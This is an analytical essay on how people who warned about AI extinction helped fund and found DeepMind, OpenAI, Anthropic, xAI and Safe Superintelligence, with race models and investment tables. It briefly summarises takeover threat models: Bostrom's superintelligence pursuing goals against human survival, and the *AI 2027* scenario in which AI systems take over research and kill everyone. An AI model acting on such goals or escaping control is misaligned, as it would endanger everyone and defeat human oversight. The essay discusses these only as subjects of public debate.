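Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested because of a warning. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours. He later joined DeepMind's board. In 2023 he said he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and to steer them towards safety.

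The explanation is a recollection, but the worry was recorded at the time. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physicist's blog post, reports that Tallinn told a Copenhagen conference in August of that year that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. He said he had no doubt that somebody would build one soon, and he wanted more people to think about the risk. His share of DeepMind was small, though. Tallinn has said that his fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

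Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, met Hassabis in 2012. As the two men later told it, Musk described Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis, who was looking for money, warned that the AI would follow people there. Musk then put about $5 million into DeepMind. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make a profit, because he thought AI might be dangerous.

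Investors who worried about AI still provided a minor part of DeepMind's funding, and the company needed far more money. *Book review*, another essay on Mallaby's history, reports that Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, according to Hodson, though *Superintelligence FAQ* gives $400 million. Musk may have accidentally helped cause the sale. Mallaby reports that he boasted about his DeepMind investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Hassabis turned him down. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis decided that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could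 promise the computing power Hassabis wanted.

Because its founders were concerned about safety, DeepMind asked Google for an ethics board. Hodson also reports a contract, drawn up by senior London barristers, that gave a governing panel control of any future AGI. Google accepted these conditions, but there is no sign that they made DeepMind more attractive. Page had long been interested in AI, and in December 2013 DeepMind had published a program that learned to play several Atari games from the pixels on the screen. That demonstration explains the price better than the founders' statements about extinction.

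The sale multiplied DeepMind's resources. By 2017 the company was spending £200 million a year on staff, a hundred times what it had raised in its first round. The early investors had made a return of about 5,000 percent, which showed other investors, without any need for a warning, that an AGI company could make them rich.

### *Superintelligence* and Altman's proposal

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argues that a machine much more intelligent than humans might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might get only one chance to design it safely. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research.

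The book probably strengthened Musk's worry and gave him something to cite, but it cannot have started that worry, because he had invested in DeepMind two years earlier and tried to buy it months before publication. Musk's quarrel with Page was at least as important. Page had called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Page's company now controlled DeepMind.

The book may have had more effect on Sam Altman, then the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In February 2014, five months before Bostrom's book came out, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI might work, and that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. A year later he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, in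 March 2015, he asked governments to regulate the technology and to give plenty of research money to groups that followed the rules. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that almost certainly no one could. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit for the benefit of the world, and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. By late June the two had agreed on a plan in which safety would be a first-class requirement.

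Altman's email is the best piece of evidence that worry about AI led to the founding of an AI company. He had published his warning three months earlier and was now proposing to build what he had warned about. The danger alone was not a reason to build it; he also had to believe that AI was coming whatever he did and that Google was the wrong company to build it. In 1941, James Conant had reasoned the same way about the prospect of Germany building the atomic bomb.

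If Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, OpenAI would change who built it without adding much to the total effort. The more OpenAI sped up AI development, the weaker this justification became. He gave no estimate in the email of when Google would build it on its own, and so no basis for judging how much OpenAI might speed it up.

Altman and Musk had already discussed the new laboratory in May and June when Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX that summer. So although there is a story that Musk and Hoffman took the idea from DeepMind, it is unlikely to have come from that meeting. They may well have learned something useful there about DeepMind's plans, and Mallaby writes that they used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

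### The promised billion

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and others. Musk suggested the $1 billion figure. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but in November Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

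He did not do so. OpenAI had collected only about $130 million in donations, 13 percent of the promised $1 billion, when it turned to investors in 2019. Musk's share was $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Measuring the effect of the warnings by the announced sum would overstate it more than sevenfold.

OpenAI's first full billion dollars came from Microsoft in July 2019. The month before, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had written to the company's leaders that he was "very, very worried" about how far it had fallen behind Google in large-scale machine learning. The email, which became public in an American antitrust case against Google, was about commercial competition rather than human extinction.

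| Investor | Investment | Reason | Best record of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | £1.4 million in DeepMind | Wanted AGI sooner and liked contrarian bets | Talk in 2009; later history |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1% of DeepMind | Hoped to displace careless investors | Public warning in 2011; interview in 2023 |
| Elon Musk | About $5 million in DeepMind | Wanted to watch a dangerous technology | Interview in 2014 |
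| Elon Musk | $38 million to OpenAI | Feared that Google would control AGI | Emails from 2015 and 2016 |
| Microsoft | $1 billion in OpenAI | Feared falling behind Google | Internal email, 2019 |

Worried donors therefore mattered most when OpenAI was small. They kept it running for about three and a half years, until it could attract a much richer company with different reasons for investing.

### What the recruits were told

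OpenAI also needed skilled people, and Google and Facebook were already paying them very well. Its public announcement mentioned both the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly", but put more weight on OpenAI's freedom from the need to make money and on publishing research openly.

For Wojciech Zaremba and other early researchers at OpenAI, the stronger attractions seem to have been the chance to work on long-term research and to share the results. Zaremba told *WIRED* in 2016 that he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers from other companies, worth two or three times his market value. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to his colleagues in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.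 Musk agreed.

Inside the group, people talked more about beating DeepMind. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the team at the launch that they were badly outmatched but in the right. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose.

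The bidding raised AI researchers' pay, which may have encouraged students to enter the field. But most of the nine founding researchers and engineers already worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on the brain, so hiring them added few people to the field.

### Musk's lawsuit

Most of these emails became public because Musk fell out with the others. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure to be undone. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping Altman and Brockman.

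The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late. OPB reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) judged that the testimony had damaged both sides by exposing the flaws and outsize ambitions of the few billionaires in charge of AI.

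The case ended because of a deadline, so the court never ruled on whether the founders had been sincere about safety. Their early emails are better evidence on that question than what they said as opponents eleven years later. But both sides chose which emails to publicise, and the founders wrote them while also trying to win each other's money and support.

A message from September 2017 is evidence that the worry was real. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that Musk's own plan for OpenAI could let him become the dictator. They had no reason to raise this with their largest donor unless it troubled them. By then each of the three men feared that somebody else would control AGI, but none concluded that OpenAI should stop.

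### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

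Several accounts of the introduction to Thiel support the remark about DeepMind. The one about OpenAI is harder to confirm. Altman's proposal to Musk mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky, and his blog recommended Bostrom. Yudkowsky probably influenced Altman indirectly, through Bostrom's book, which draws on Yudkowsky's work, and through readers such as Muehlhauser. The two had apparently not met. According to Smoking Robot, Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that he could not remember ever meeting Altman.

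Altman also had a reason to be unkind to Yudkowsky, who had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders did would matter by comparison. On a podcast in early 2023, Yudkowsky said that he had cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which quotes the podcast, shares Émile P. Torres's suspicion that Altman was trolling Yudkowsky by giving him credit for the company.

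### Would others have built it?

Neural networks became commercially important for reasons unrelated to warnings. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a competition for programs that identify objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid for the three men's tiny company, and Google bought it in March 2013 for about $44 million. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new laboratory that December.

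These companies wanted better image search, speech recognition and advertising. Google had been running a neural network project, Google Brain, since 2011. Hinton knew about the dangers. *Book review* quotes a conversation in which Bostrom asked him why he did the research even though he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

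Vicarious, another AGI company, was founded in California in 2010 and raised $15 million in 2012 from Thiel's venture capital firm and Good Ventures. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an essay from that time, imagined a worst case in which this led to $450 million of AGI projects over ten years, or about 1,500 years of researchers' work. DeepMind's staff costs for 2017 alone were more than half that sum. The writer was right to expect a surge of investment but greatly underestimated its size. Most of the money came from large technology companies.

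All this makes it very likely that somebody would have built powerful AI without DeepMind or OpenAI, but it might have taken longer. Google Brain was mostly interested in useful products, and many academics still thought talk of AGI was embarrassing. DeepMind hired hundreds of talented researchers to work on AGI openly. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about a decade earlier than experts had predicted, though Facebook was also working on Go.

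OpenAI's effect on timing is clearest with chatbots. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had described two capable chatbots but not released them to the public. OpenAI was more willing than Google to bet on much larger models of the same kind, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby writes that OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, was about to release a chatbot. He concludes that once people had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and he reports that Hassabis told him a few months later, "This is wartime".

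Without OpenAI, Google or another company would probably have released a similar product a year or two later. This is a guess, but a decade's delay is implausible because Google already had unreleased chatbots. Even a year or two is a large effect for one company, and it came during a period of very fast growth. How much of that effect was due to the warnings depends on whether Altman would have started an AI laboratory without them. His February 2014 blog post suggests that he might have, but the laboratory would probably have been an ordinary company, and it is doubtful that Musk would have funded it.

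Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, pointing out that much of Mallaby's own evidence has Altman and Musk starting the race for reasons unrelated to China. Both may be right, since a race could have been likely in the long run and still have started early because a few wealthy men quarrelled.

### Torres's criticism and the investors' defence

Torres reasonably claims that DeepMind might not have started when it did without Yudkowsky's conference. The larger claim, that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who warned about it, is much harder to defend, because Thiel wanted AGI quickly and Hassabis had planned for it since he was a student. It also depends on the assumption that Google, Facebook and Microsoft would have stopped at image search. But Torres is right that people who worried about AGI helped set up the competition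 they now deplore.

Tallinn argues that critics exaggerate the effect of his investments, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and AI would have advanced about as fast without him. Investing also gave him some influence and profits that he could spend on AI safety.

The argument works well when more investors want to buy shares than a company will accept, because Tallinn's money then replaces somebody else's. It fits DeepMind's early years less well. Thiel had pulled out by late 2012, and Mallaby describes DeepMind as uncomfortably short of funds, though Hodson says it had plenty of cash when it sold itself to Google. If money was short, Tallinn's investment added to DeepMind's total funding, and he may have done more to speed the company up than his 1 percent suggests.

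Tallinn has conceded that the criticism is fair if one judges the policy he shares with other worried investors, rather than his own decision alone. Each investor can truthfully say that the company would have survived without his money, but no one can say that of all their money together, especially at OpenAI, where Musk alone gave more than a quarter of the donations.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He told Semafor that the companies' leaders were worried in private but tried in public to avoid any step that would address the problem. Several laboratories he had funded, including Anthropic, had just declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

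## Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence: companies founded by people who warned

Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they expected somebody to build AGI and did not want it to be Google. Between 2021 and 2024, people who had helped found or run OpenAI started three competitors for much the same reason. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Musk founded xAI and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. All three had already said publicly that AI might destroy humanity.

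### Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He had told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, as Torres recounts in Salon. His sister Daniela was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that he preferred to build a company whose safety practices others would feel pressure to copy.

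Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021 and provided $25 million of it himself. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Both men were large donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Many of its members fear AGI. Tallinn and Moskovitz might otherwise have given the money to charity, so their funding probably increased total investment in AI.

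The founders already had experience in the field. When Anthropic (2021) announced the round, it listed the team's earlier research on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and on scaling laws, which predict how much models improve as they grow. If they had not been worried about safety, most of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI and kept building larger models.

Sam Bankman-Fried, another effective altruist and the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round in April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. About $500 million of that came from FTX, roughly 70 percent of what Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold its stake, nearly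 8 percent of Anthropic, for about $1.3 billion.

By then Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. It had an ordinary commercial reason to invest, since it sells computing power and its competitor Microsoft already had a partnership with OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but growth had slowed and the company was making an operating loss again (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*), about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing outside that total.

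On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising more money than any previous stock market listing. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion when trading closed that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The $704 million from its first two funding rounds was less than 1 percent of the roughly $81 billion it raised in the listing. Worried investors mattered most while the company was small, as they did at OpenAI.

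Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, or $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The pledge makes greed a less convincing motive, though they would still keep about $28 billion.

### xAI

Nevada's business records show that Musk registered xAI on 9 March 2023. The pause letter he signed appeared on 22 March, and he announced the company almost four months later. The letter cannot have prompted him to start xAI, since he was already preparing to compete with the laboratories he was asking to pause.

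When he launched xAI on 12 July, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He hoped instead to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would want to keep humanity around because it found people interesting. He had been warning about AI for nine years, so his worry was probably real. But he had other reasons to start an AI company, including his quarrel with Altman and his ownership of Twitter, which gave him a huge supply of training text. He would probably have started one even if he had not been worried.

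xAI had raised about $135 million by December 2023 and raised another $6 billion in May 2024. One investor in the larger round was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay in 2023 dismissing the fear that AI would kill everyone. The firm can hardly have invested because it believed Musk's warnings.

In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in only 122 days. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Musk's company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in its stock market listing that June.

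### Safe Superintelligence

In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote on OpenAI's website that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. That November Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would improve its abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

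Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and a reported value of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Investors may have taken a warning about AI as a sign of its power, but Sutskever's reputation is a simpler explanation. Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product and did not make the danger of AI its main selling point.

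| | Anthropic | xAI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2021 | March 2023 | June 2024 |
| Reason for building anyway | Others would copy a careful company | A pause was unrealistic | A company without products could put safety first |
| First known funding | $124 million | About $135 million | $1 billion |
| Latest known position | Public company worth about $1.75 trillion at its first close, November 2026 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Valued at $32 billion in April 2025; no product by the end of that year |

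### If AGI is coming anyway

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports, from a philosophy teacher's experience, that many students who understand the argument that AI could kill everyone ask why anybody is still building it. The companies' founders usually answer that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better to have a careful developer at the front, which can study the most powerful models, set an example and perhaps get there first. Anthropic gave a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It said that less cautious competitors would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

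Some evidence suggests that other companies follow Anthropic's example. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for AI models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before a summit that November, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit.

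As with OpenAI, the argument weakens the more the new company speeds up AI, and critics object that each entrant hires researchers, buys chips and frightens the others into hurrying. The best example is Anthropic, which trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But the false rumour that hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT that November was about Anthropic. OpenAI rushed because Anthropic existed as a competitor, even though Anthropic had held Claude back.

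Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The claim that AGI is coming anyway then becomes partly self-fulfilling.

The argument also holds only if the careful company stays careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that rivals who see coming second as an infinite loss will dismantle their safeguards to go faster. Anthropic took at least a step in that direction when it abandoned its promise, and stopping would be very expensive for a company with $895 billion in commitments.

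### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

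Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A third team raises it to 67 percent. In this version of the model, entry never lowers the risk.

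It can do so if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Let k = en − e + 1. The risk is then

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

With e = 0.5, k is 1.5 for two teams and 2 for three. If µ = 1, a third team raises the risk from 56 percent to 62.5 percent. But if µ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 3.1 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

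In this model, information can increase the risk. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 56 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know each other's as well. A developer that reveals its progress by issuing a warning, as in Ding's model, could therefore increase the risk.

The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a new team makes AGI arrive sooner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include time in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows development. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

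They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer competitors, reaching AGI is worth the expense and the danger to a firm. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why a founder sincerely warns about AI while building it.

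In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can persuade others to slow down too, and a cautious government project can have a similar effect. This gives a careful developer some reason to enter, but only if its competitors believe it will stay careful. Anthropic made such a commitment less convincing when it dropped its promise to stop.

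All the teams in the 2013 model have the same preferences, so none is more careful by nature. A simpler example shows how a more careful entrant might affect the risk. Suppose two companies each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a third enters with a 5 percent chance. The table shows the total risk in two cases, one where any of them can cause a disaster independently and one where only the first to build AGI can, with each equally likely to be first.

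| After entry, the original companies | Their risk | Total risk if any company can cause a disaster | Total risk if only the first can |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 10% each | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| Copy a few precautions | 9% each | 21.3% | 7.7% |
| Copy many precautions | 6% each | 16.1% | 5.7% |
| Cut corners to keep up | 13% each | 28.1% | 10.3% |

In the second row, the average risk per company falls from 10 to 7.7 percent, but the total rises to 21.3 percent if any company can cause a disaster, because there is one more company. In the third row, entry lowers the risk on either assumption. These figures are invented, and they leave out the newcomer's effect on timing. If the newcomer brings AGI forward by a year, everyone has a year less to find better precautions, which might raise all the risks after entry.

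### Researchers who joined and researchers who left

Nobody seems to have published a count of the researchers who joined AI companies out of concern for safety, but there are individual cases. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August to concentrate on making AI behave as people intend. Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists, according to a New York Times article that Torres cites.

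SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It did not measure why they moved, and Anthropic was also growing fast and paying well. Moves between the two companies also don't bring new people into the field. The Times article suggests the warnings did attract newcomers, since it describes many young people taking up AI because effective altruists talked so much about its dangers.

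Jacob Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he chose because he thought it was more cautious. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his concern about safety led him to a job making Anthropic's models more capable. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and left the industry. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

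He objected to private companies making this decision. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

Neither company immediately commented, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that people inside Anthropic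 believe the warnings, because he was criticising his own employer's preparations while it was getting ready to sell shares.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon also told readers not to underestimate AI, which would soon be able to "revolutionize any field overnight". An investor could have read that as a recommendation to invest. Anthropic completed its record share sale ten weeks later, so the warning did not deter enough buyers to stop it. It is much harder to tell whether the warning attracted any buyers, because by then they could also see that Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

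## AI investment before and after the main risk publications

By the time Coxon resigned, people had been issuing well-known public warnings about AI for twelve years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In March 2023 it published another letter, calling for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but no major laboratory announced one. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

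*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, followed in April 2025. It described AI systems taking over AI research and, in one of its two endings, killing everyone. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow the technology down.

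If warnings like these attract money, investment should have grown faster after at least some of them.

### The money, year by year

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), adds up private funding, takeovers, purchases of minority stakes and public share sales. Private funding is the best guide to new money, because a takeover mostly pays a company's previous owners.

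Capital spending is separate from deals and goes mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. Charles Fitzgerald, a technology investor, tracks it for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on his blog, Platformonomics. *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives the figure for 2023 and the forecast for 2026, and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. The two figures for earlier years come from the chart website Voronoi and are probably too low to compare fairly with these, since Voronoi's total for 2024 is $27 billion below Fitzgerald's. Adding deals to capital spending could count some money twice, because AI companies use much of their funding to rent computing power from these same four firms.

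All sums are in billions of dollars.

| Year | AI deals of all kinds | Private funding (from 2021) | Capital spending, four firms | Warnings | Technical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | | | *Superintelligence* (July) | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | | 23.8 | Open letter (January) | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | | | | AlphaGo's victory (March) |
| 2017 | 53.7 | | | | Transformer (June) |
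| 2018 | 79.6 | | | | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | | | | |
| 2020 | 221.9 | | 94.2 | | GPT-3 (mid-year) |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | | | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | | | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 155 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) | GPT-4 (March) |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 251 | | OpenAI's first reasoning model (September) |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 416 | *AI 2027* (April), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | DeepSeek's R1 (January) |
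| 2026 | | | 720–740 (forecast) | Employees' letter (July) | Claude Mythos (April) |

The next table gives the growth in deals around each event.

| Event | Year before | Same year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | no figure | +31% | +34% |
| Open letter, 2015 | +31% | +34% | +33% |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | +34% | +33% | +59% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | +30% | +115% | +63% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | +63% | −30% | −21% |
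| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | −30% | −21% | +26% |
| *AI 2027* and the book, 2025 | +26% | +130% | no figure yet |

*Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter had no visible effect on AI investment. If the value of deals had kept growing at the 2014 rate, it would have reached $24.9 billion in 2015, about $0.5 billion less than the actual total. Bostrom's book may have helped persuade Altman to start OpenAI, but the laboratory was at first far too small to noticeably affect these totals.

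None of the seven warnings appeared during the boom from 2019 to 2021, when deals grew three and a half times. Interest rates were very low and the pandemic had made technology shares popular. As rates rose, deals fell by 44 percent in two years. Swings this large would easily hide an extra $5 billion drawn in by a warning.

Yearly investment totals also obscure the effect of ChatGPT. Deals fell in the year after its release, although an earlier edition of the Stanford index reported that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. Since the totals do not show the effect of such a major launch, they cannot rule out an effect from the pause letter.

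### The break in 2023

Capital spending is more revealing. It grew by 72 percent a year at the four firms and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Spending had stalled before then. The five firms spent $162 billion in 2022, according to the investment website Paasa (2026), and the four without Oracle spent $155 billion in 2023.

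The rapid growth therefore began around the time of the pause letter and the extinction statement. It also began a few months after ChatGPT and just after GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight days before the letter.

The differences between the four firms help to separate these causes. All four could read the warnings, but only Microsoft had a partnership with OpenAI, and it moved first, raising its capital spending by 45 percent in 2023. Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs that year. Google declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, three months before the pause letter, but took more than a year to speed up data centre construction substantially, according to Platformonomics. This pattern fits a race to match a competitor's product. The warnings might have reinforced Google's or Meta's worry about falling behind, but ChatGPT explains the break without them.

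The firms' later explanations of their spending are also about customers. In his report on the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald counts each firm's mentions of superintelligence and finds none by Amazon or Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the spending by predicting that the company's cloud business would grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years.

### The surge of 2025

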